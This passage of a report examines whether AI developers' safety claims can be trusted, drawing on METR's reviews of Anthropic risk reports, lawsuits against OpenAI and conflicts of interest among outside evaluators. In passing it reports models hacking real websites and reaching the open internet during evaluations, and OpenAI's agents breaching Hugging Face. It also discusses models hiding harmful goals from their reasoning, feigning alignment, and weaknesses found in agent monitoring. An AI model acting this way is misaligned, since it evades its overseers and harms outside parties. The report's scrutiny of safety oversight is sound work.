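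None of the companies in the table develops a leading AI model. The SEC may be widening its attention, since its enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said in an interview in October 2026 that it was examining what AI companies tell investors. The report of the interview did not name any of those companies, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026).

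Enforcement could also make some claims harder to check. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with concrete figures that others can verify. A vendor could follow this advice by testing its product properly, but replacing "98.3% accurate" with "highly accurate" would be cheaper. Workado's number was misleading but specific enough for the FTC to trace it to a set of research abstracts.

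## Are AI developers' safety claims reliable?

The best-documented safety claims come from Anthropic. Outside reviewers have agreed that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, but they found some of its evidence weak, and in August 2026 the company sounded more certain in public than in private. Other developers' claims are harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, interviews and a resignation. Some critics instead complain that AI companies exaggerate danger to make their products seem powerful. Outsiders have checked two such warnings, both about hacking, and found the danger largely real.

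### Anthropic's early risk reports

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. The pilot report covered sabotage, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in software for a future model to exploit. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed that it was low.

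METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report seems to have improved the report. According to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an early version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new.

Several of the remaining issues were about reasoning rather than facts. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably carry out complex plans, partly because people could still trick it with prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). METR thought this was very weak evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. Anthropic also relied on Opus 4's written reasoning to detect harmful goals, but METR thought the model might act on such a goal without mentioning it there. Neither point changed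 METR's conclusion, because METR considered Opus 4 too limited to be a serious threat.

METR was much more critical in its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. That section, which Anthropic wrote in February, covers the risk that AI could take over research and development, including the work of building better AI. Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model doing this to be very low. METR accepted that conclusion but did not think Anthropic had adequately supported it.

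Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its employees used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing may have influenced the answers. A small sample can miss a minority view entirely. For example, if 14% of a company's researchers would say a model could do their job, a random sample of 20 researchers would include none of them about 5% of the time.

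Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative. One answer can't have changed the overall result much, and nothing suggests the mistake was deliberate. But it presumably helped Anthropic's case, and nobody outside the company could have found it from the published summary alone.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the February report. It agreed because, after the model's release, METR's own tests found that Opus 4.6 could not do research independently in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. In March, METR had also agreed with a separate report that the risk of sabotage by the same model was very low but not negligible, but it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

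Anthropic's safety claim about Opus 4.6 was probably right, but the reasons it gave were not good enough at the time. This matters because people most need safety claims before a release, when there is no public experience with the model to check them against. A developer may also never release a model that its own staff use, in which case there will never be any public experience with it.

METR's agreement is also a judgement rather than a test against outcomes. If ten models each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a 60% chance that none of them did, so a clean record over ten models wouldn't show whether the risk per model was 5% or a much safer 0.1%.

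### What Anthropic admitted in August

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, covering February to mid-July. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how the ratings changed. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer would reject) from "very low" to "low". It also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after finding a gap it had missed for eleven months in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous material. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had become too capable for the best tests to measure.

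Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes embarrassing disclosures by Anthropic. In one evaluation, models had unintended open internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when security failures at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. It also disclosed that, in one case, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring.

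Mowshowitz, who is often harsh about AI companies, was grateful for the report and thought Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to. A company that cared only about looking safe would have left these incidents out. But the incidents also weaken the report's case for low risk, which depends partly on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaving models. Anthropic had failed to notice models on the open internet more than a hundred thousand times. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection of this kind and then keeps its conclusion unchanged. Anthropic's account of what went wrong may therefore be more reliable than its judgment of how worrying it is.

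Anthropic had also reworded some of the thresholds that its models must not cross without extra precautions. The threshold for new biological weapons used to cover other ways a model might help, but now covers only whether it can replace scarce human experts. Mowshowitz expects the company to behave sensibly whatever the wording, but a company that sets its own thresholds can always avoid crossing one by moving it.

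### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest gap between Anthropic's public and private claims concerned how much AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains an early-warning threshold. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects two years of model improvement, at the earlier rate, in a single year, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speedup.

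METR read both the public report and a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Zinner quote the wording.

| | Public report | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI doubled the speed? | Research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| What did leading indicators show? | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" | A central estimate just below 2; METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator |

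The public wording was literally true of the central estimate, as LexisNexis's claim about "hallucination-free" citations may have been. But many readers would take "less than a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, not 1.97, and would think Anthropic was confident that the figure was below 2. If the errors in an estimate of 1.97 follow a bell curve and are typically 0.3 in either direction, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower that chance somewhat, but not enough to justify a flat "not yet". Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

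In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold, but they did not find that Anthropic was wrong about this. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

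Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. That threshold refers to how fast the models improve, and doubling that takes a much bigger increase in what each researcher does. Readers could also misunderstand the claim as being about researchers' output, and picture them getting perhaps one and a half times as much done.

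In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) roughly calculates how much faster developers would have to find better methods to double the pace of AI progress. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast.

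Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for less demanding assumptions and gives a range of four to nine times as much labour at the start of the speed-up. The figure might be ten times by now, because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. In an informal poll in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence, but the estimate is far above one and a half times.

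METR also made its own estimate, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures:

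- On a combined index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Across all developers' models, the pace was 1.4 times the earlier one.
- AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speed-up, though METR was very unsure of this.

If the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold doesn't require AI to account for the whole doubling, so this would probably meet it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The opposite conclusion is also defensible, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look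 bigger than it was. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic came closer to METR's figure for the speed-up than people with less to gain did. In September, Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

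### Anthropic says it has met the threshold

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn, mostly through the documents for its share sale. Zinner compared three versions. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already happened once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold.

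Anthropic said this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The day before, it had published a technical description of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and said it didn't believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That is compatible with the later statement, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

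Acting on a forecast makes sense because benchmark scores reflect how quickly a company's research was moving when it built the models. By the time the scores show that progress has doubled in speed, that research is months old. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts, but they are among the things it could not describe publicly.

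Anthropic's public answer changed from "not yet" to "met" in less than three months. Some of that change may reflect real progress, since METR's estimate for October includes newer internal models. But Anthropic's private wording in August shows that it already thought the answer might be yes, so part of the change was in what it was willing to tell the public.

Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of it from an amended share-sale document.

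### Lawsuits and a resignation at OpenAI

Anthropic's dispute with METR is about risks that may never materialize, but OpenAI's critics say its product has already hurt people. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight US state attorneys general did so on October 14. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported that month in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

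These are allegations, and individual tragedies can't show how often a chatbot fails. If one user in a million came to serious harm, a product with 500 million users would have 500 victims, enough for many lawsuits, but its maker could still truthfully say that serious harm was extremely rare. Much as with Workado's detector, the question for the courts is what an ordinary customer would have understood by the company's assurances and whether the company had evidence for them. OpenAI's reply doesn't answer that question, because protections can lead the industry and still be inadequate.

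David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

Few people can have known more about how OpenAI made its safety claims than the person who resigned. But people who resign in protest are naturally less happy with a company than those who stay, and a complaint about culture doesn't identify a false statement. The departure may matter more for future reports, which could become more reassuring simply because the doubters have left.

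### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

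Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview released on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements can be true. Suppose a company's models usually improve by 10 points a year. Progress gets harder, and the company's researchers alone would now manage only 6 points, but AI contributes the other 4. AI is then a major factor in the improvement, although the pace hasn't changed. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster if each release is a smaller step. Some of the gains Kavukcuoglu described may also have come after the period the October report covered.

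DeepMind's two explanations of Gemini 4 Argon are harder to reconcile, if that model is among the recent gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind. In October, DeepMind told people reading about its risks that computing power and investment were responsible and that AI had not sped up its progress. In November, it told people reading about its products that AI deserved a large share of the credit. At the very least, it emphasized different things to different audiences. An outside assessment like METR's could show which account is closer to the truth.

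### Do companies exaggerate danger to advertise power?

Developers can advertise a model's capabilities by saying it is too dangerous to release. Anthropic faced suspicion of doing this in April 2026, when it restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Selected organizations could use the model to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

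*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic's claim was therefore right about exploiting flaws, an important skill, but unproven about finding them. Most of the vendors' accuracy claims did worse when outsiders tested them.

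Anthropic may have benefited from the publicity, but it also gave up sales by holding the model back. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Skeptics may see the short delay as a sign that the warning was marketing, while people who trust Anthropic may say the two months gave defenders a head start and the company time to build safeguards. Epoch AI's finding doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive, but it doesn't need to, since a warning can be true even if it is also good advertising.

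OpenAI's warning about its own models has stronger support. It rated the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested them on its hardest simulated company network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the institute reported that both models compromised the network without help in every completed run, and that this supported OpenAI's rating.

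The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the institute had not deliberately created a way in, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

Hacking is the easiest AI danger to test, because testers can see whether a model breaks into a network. Nobody can run a similar test of whether AI might cause human extinction, so hacking tests can't show whether companies exaggerate the larger dangers they warn about.

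### Which way the incentives push

Companies have the strongest reasons to understate risk when the danger is in a product they already sell. Customers may hesitate, regulators may step in, and anyone who later sues can quote the company's own warning. Crossing a threshold can also be expensive. Zinner says Anthropic's plans now include detailed records of critical development work, AI systems that watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and other AI, and ambitious new security research. A company that expects such costs has a reason to prefer "less than 2" to "roughly 2".

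Secrecy also makes safety claims harder to check. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions had this effect on METR's work, but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. Brinsa reports that he also agreed with many of METR's conclusions. His concern about other labs may be sincere, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead. Either way, a company has the most reason to withhold the evidence that would most help outsiders judge the risk.

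Developers have an incentive to overstate risk, mainly because a fact that alarms the public can also attract investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale document as saying that self-improving AI is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. An investor who believed this would have welcomed the news on November 10 that the company had met its threshold. Securities law adds to the incentive, because investors are more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it exaggerated. A large developer might also gain if public fear led to rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

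Companies can satisfy both sets of incentives by describing the danger as serious but placing it in the future or in the industry as a whole. Anthropic based its threshold decision on models it had not yet built, and judged that the one it had just released fell short of the threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic's policy also contains recommendations for the industry, but the company says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". There is a fair argument for this, since a company that slowed down alone might only hand the lead to a less careful one, but without that commitment Anthropic gives up little by issuing the warning.

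By the same reasoning, a warning is more believable when it could immediately cost the company business. OpenAI's "Critical" rating was such a warning because it applied to models OpenAI was already selling.

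## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

None of the main outside evaluators is fully independent of the developers whose models it tests. Some sell services to those developers. Others refuse developers' money but depend on them for early access to models and for confidential information. Developers can usually remove some of what these evaluators write. The terms of these arrangements improved during 2026, especially at Anthropic, but the public still could not see much of the most important evidence.

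A developer can put pressure on an evaluator in ways other than payment. The Gujarat trial changed who chose the pollution auditors as well as who paid them, and Ke and Yu found that stock analysts biased their forecasts to keep their access to company managers. Five questions therefore help in judging any evaluator's independence: who chooses it, who pays it, who gives it access, who can cut its text, and what it would lose by displeasing the developer. The table lists the usual answers for four kinds of evaluator, although agreements differ and some are confidential.

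| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who gives access | Who can cut the text | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Developer and METR agree to work together | Donors; developers add free use of their models | Developer | Developer, within agreed limits | Unreleased models and internal data |
| Consulting firms such as Accenture | Client | Usually the client | Client | Depends on the contract | Fees and other business |
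| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK taxpayers | Developer, for unreleased models | Unclear | Early access to models |
| Benchmark companies that sell to developers | They choose which models to test, but developers may submit some | Developers that buy their other services | Developer, for unreleased models | The benchmark company | Sales and early access |

### Firms that sell evaluations

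Like a borrower that hires a credit rating agency, a developer that hires a consulting firm to evaluate its models can agree on the scope and fee in advance and hire a different firm next time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) lists Accenture, a large consulting firm, among the company's evaluators. It is unclear who pays for Accenture's work and what Accenture may publish.

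An evaluator's largest conflict of interest may come from its other business rather than the evaluation fee. Suppose a consulting firm earns $2 million a year from evaluating a developer's models and $50 million from helping other companies use them. It would have a good reason to keep the developer happy even if it did the evaluations for free. Stock analysts had a similar conflict when their banks earned underwriting fees from the companies the analysts covered.

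Consulting firms can also evaluate AI for the customers who buy it. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, does this for its clients, as Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, said that many evaluations ignore how often a model writes software with security flaws and how much its answers vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it has an interest in saying this. Still, a firm that works for the buyer has more reason to look for such faults than one that works for the developer. But a client who has paid for a test has little reason to share the results, so other customers may learn nothing from it.

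### Companies that sell both tests and training data

Companies that benchmark AI models can also sell to the developers they rank. Scale AI, for example, supplies developers with training data and publishes rankings of their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) warns about the financial incentives of such private evaluators, and about biases that can arise even when the evaluator acts in good faith.

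Suppose a company has the same experts write practice problems for one developer and a secret test of every developer's models. No test questions leak, but the practice problems and the test both reflect the experts' habits, such as the topics they like and the way they phrase questions. That developer's model will probably do better on the test than an equally capable model whose developer bought its data elsewhere. This advantage involves no cheating, and the company's staff may not notice it.

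Secret tests have a real advantage, because models often see the questions in public tests during training. But outsiders can't inspect a secret test for bias, so they have to trust the company that runs it. Scale AI has another conflict of interest as well, since Meta, which develops its own models, bought about 49% of the company in June 2025. (Maini had an interest too, having worked at DatologyAI, another company in the training-data business.)

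None of this shows that Scale AI's rankings favour anyone. Only three of the coding scores described earlier from its research arm can be compared with developers' own claims, which is too few to reveal a pattern. A better test would follow Michaely and Womack's study of brokerage firms and compare how a benchmark company scores its clients and its non-clients, relative to other testers' scores. Researchers would need to know who the clients were.

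Developers can also influence a benchmark by paying for its creation, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported in 2024 that Anthropic was offering to pay outside organizations to build tests for advanced models. Anthropic announced the offer, so readers could take the funding into account. But even a funder that discloses its role can affect which abilities and dangers get tested.

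### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has no sales to protect, and a developer can't replace it with a more lenient government body. But it still needs developers' help. It tested OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with the models' safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't arrange. OpenAI presumably made this possible and could decline next time. Ministers may also want AI companies to invest in Britain, so the institute could still have reason to be tactful even though it is publicly funded.

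The institute's published finding was alarming, but it supported OpenAI's own rating of the models' hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of whether the institute would publish a result that contradicted a developer. A finding that the developer had disputed would be a better sign of independence.

### METR's funding

METR has gone further than most evaluators to avoid taking developers' money. METR says it relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and its funders include The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

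METR accepts large numbers of free tokens from developers. Tokens are the small units of text that AI companies charge for when people use their models, so METR is getting the companies' main product for free. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR could probably use donations to pay for its use of public models. But it couldn't buy access to the company's unreleased models or its records of how its staff use AI.

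### What METR gave up for access

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, describes what METR agreed to in exchange for that access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models, see the models' unedited written reasoning, and use confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

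The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. However, until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without the public knowing it had taken part. It could apparently do this even after reading METR's private report about it.

When developers can withdraw from an evaluation without public disclosure, the published reports can be biased as a set even if every sentence in them is accurate. If half of all developers have a serious safety problem, and half of those withdraw after seeing the evaluator's findings, only a third of the remaining developers will have one. This resembles borrowers shopping for credit ratings, except that the companies withhold bad results instead of looking for better ones. Four of the largest developers stayed to the end, so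 the harm in this case may have been small.

The companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It said that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had influenced its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

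A careful researcher would leave out weak, irrelevant claims anyway, but doing so biases the report if the evaluator keeps equally weak claims that flatter the company. For example, if an evaluator has 10 flattering and 10 unflattering borderline observations and drops five of the unflattering ones, readers will see twice as many good points as bad ones. Avoiding comparisons between companies does more certain harm, because customers and regulators often need to know which developer is more careful, and companies have less reason to improve if nobody ranks them.

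METR stands by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step forward, though it also said it had not designed the process to hold companies robustly to account. METR deserves credit for being open about these compromises, but the pressure it described came from companies that had paid it no fees.

### Why evaluators need access more than analysts do

Stock analysts similarly depended on managers, but an analyst whose calls went unanswered could still read the company's published accounts and talk to its customers. An evaluator without access can test only what the public can use, and a developer's strongest model may be available only to its own staff.

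Analysts also knew that the next quarterly report would expose an inflated forecast, whereas an evaluator who understates the risk of a catastrophe may never be proved wrong. Several analysts typically covered a large company, so one of them might say what the others wouldn't, but very few organizations get inside access to an AI developer.

Anthropic also depends on METR. A large company would hardly notice if one of its analysts stopped covering it, but Anthropic has publicly promised outside assessment and needs evaluators whom people believe. METR would be hard to replace, and its departure would embarrass Anthropic. This gives METR some bargaining power, provided that a breakup would be public, though silent exits took away much of that power.

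### How the terms changed in 2026

METR's agreements with developers became more open during 2026, but the change was uneven.

| Review | Could the company block it? | What could the company remove? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers, May | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted only redactions that it considered highly relevant |
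| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 20 | Yes | Any part of the review | Anthropic removed nothing |
| Speed of Anthropic's AI research, November 5 | Not under the policy Anthropic announced in October | Any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said so |

The October 20 review is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had agreed to it under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic asked only for minor changes, mostly to wording. This is reassuring about this review, but when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows.

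Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced a new approach in which a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and could use roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

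Anthropic has said that evaluators need expertise and independence. Expertise includes knowing how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. To be independent, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions better than most, apart from its free tokens. The operational condition is harder to meet for a team that works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment.

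Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes under this arrangement, but it can require redactions within narrow categories it defined in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

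Anthropic gives two reasons for limiting publication. Some information could help people misuse AI, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company has and how it trains its models. Both reasons are legitimate, but EconoTimes reports that Anthropic itself decides what falls into either category, so it has the final say in any disagreement.

In its November assessment, METR said Anthropic had a broader power to redact any non-public information. The two organizations may have agreed on different terms for that assessment. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

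Anthropic had removed much less a year earlier. When METR reviewed the company's pilot risk report in October 2025, Anthropic asked it to comment on the redactions, and METR judged them small and justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers more about one of the redacted passages.

The heavier redactions in 2026 may reflect evaluators' deeper access rather than greater secrecy at Anthropic. The October 2026 review used only Anthropic's internal risk report, so it contained little new confidential information, while the November assessment drew on a large amount of other confidential data. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that it can't publish, so its conclusions may be better informed but are harder for the public to check.

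### The dispute over METR

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that METR can't do the job Anthropic has given it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, was responding to a September essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges answers the question in the title with a flat no, for several reasons:

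- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- METR takes no cash from developers, but its free tokens are worth a great deal of money.
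- METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

The funding argument is the weakest of these. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always intended the RAND money for METR, but admits there is no proof. The sum is also only about a seventh of the commitments METR raised in six months. And donors who pay METR to study catastrophic risks could just as easily want it to find some. Curi reports that some evaluators, including people at METR, have faced criticism for ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people are worried about AI. These ties could push an evaluator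 in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

The social ties between evaluators and AI companies are better documented. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators of the breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

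AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well qualified to test its models. They have a point, because few people know how to test an advanced AI model, whereas the auditors in Gujarat only had to know how to measure soot. But the shortage of experts only explains why the conflicts of interest exist. It doesn't make them harmless. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Gyges suggests that an accounting firm should publicly review METR for conflicts, which would be a stronger check and wouldn't require technical knowledge of AI.

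A small team can be useful if it chooses what to examine. If 50 of a developer's safety decisions were bad, and METR looked closely at a random 5% of all the decisions, it would have a 92% chance of examining at least one of the bad ones. With only ten bad decisions, the chance would be 40%. METR would have to recognize a bad decision when it saw one. It would also have to draw the sample itself, because the method wouldn't work if the developer steered METR towards the company's best work.

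METR has published unflattering findings about AI companies' systems. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported similar results from a test of OpenAI's system, conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. Outsiders could not have found these weaknesses without the companies' permission, which is the best argument for voluntary access. But the companies had invited people to look for fixable flaws, so they may have welcomed these findings more than they would have welcomed a verdict that a model was too dangerous to use.

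Gyges also accuses METR of letting people believe that it is something like a regulator. METR had tried to prevent an earlier version of this misunderstanding in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude was only an informal pilot and should not be considered an audit. METR added that it did not mean to claim to provide meaningful oversight. Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors, which the company repeated in October, is a much larger claim than METR made.

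Gyges wrote this criticism a month before Anthropic published its detailed terms. Anthropic gave up the veto in those terms, which addresses part of the criticism, but METR still has no legal right to stay. Ending such a well-publicized arrangement would at least attract attention, but a company could also answer questions more slowly or invite a smaller team next time, and outsiders might never notice.

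### Publishing the evidence

Readers would need to trust an evaluator less if they could see its evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict on whether a company's risks are acceptable. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

Cotra argues, in part, that auditors do not yet have much to verify. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established standards, but AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for that, and researchers have no settled way to measure the danger. Cotra would therefore have investigators work more like scientists, proposing explanations and looking for evidence that could test them.

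Published evidence would also let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends a month inside a company and reports only that the risk is low, outsiders can't tell whether it was thorough or lenient. If it has to publish its evidence and methods, other scientists can spot weak reasoning, and a company gains less by choosing a lenient evaluator. Outsiders would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust it to get every difficult judgement right. Cotra also hopes that rival developers would learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share in private.

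METR's November assessment shows how difficult this is. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outside scientists would have been most useful here, but they couldn't see the evidence. Brinsa complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. METR did tell readers that important evidence was missing, which is better than letting them assume they had seen everything. But like the students who knew their adviser was paid for high guesses, readers couldn't tell how large a correction to make.

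Others might not be able to repeat the tests even with complete publication. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators use inconsistent methods and that repeating a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret. EconoTimes, which reported the remarks, also said that Hugging Face was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

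In September, Elon Musk proposed instead that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would have the expertise and no wish to flatter, but it would benefit from a damaging verdict and would see the secrets that Anthropic's redactions protect.

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary openness was good but relying on their goodwill was not enough. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

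## What does the financial record suggest about current AI rules and proposals?

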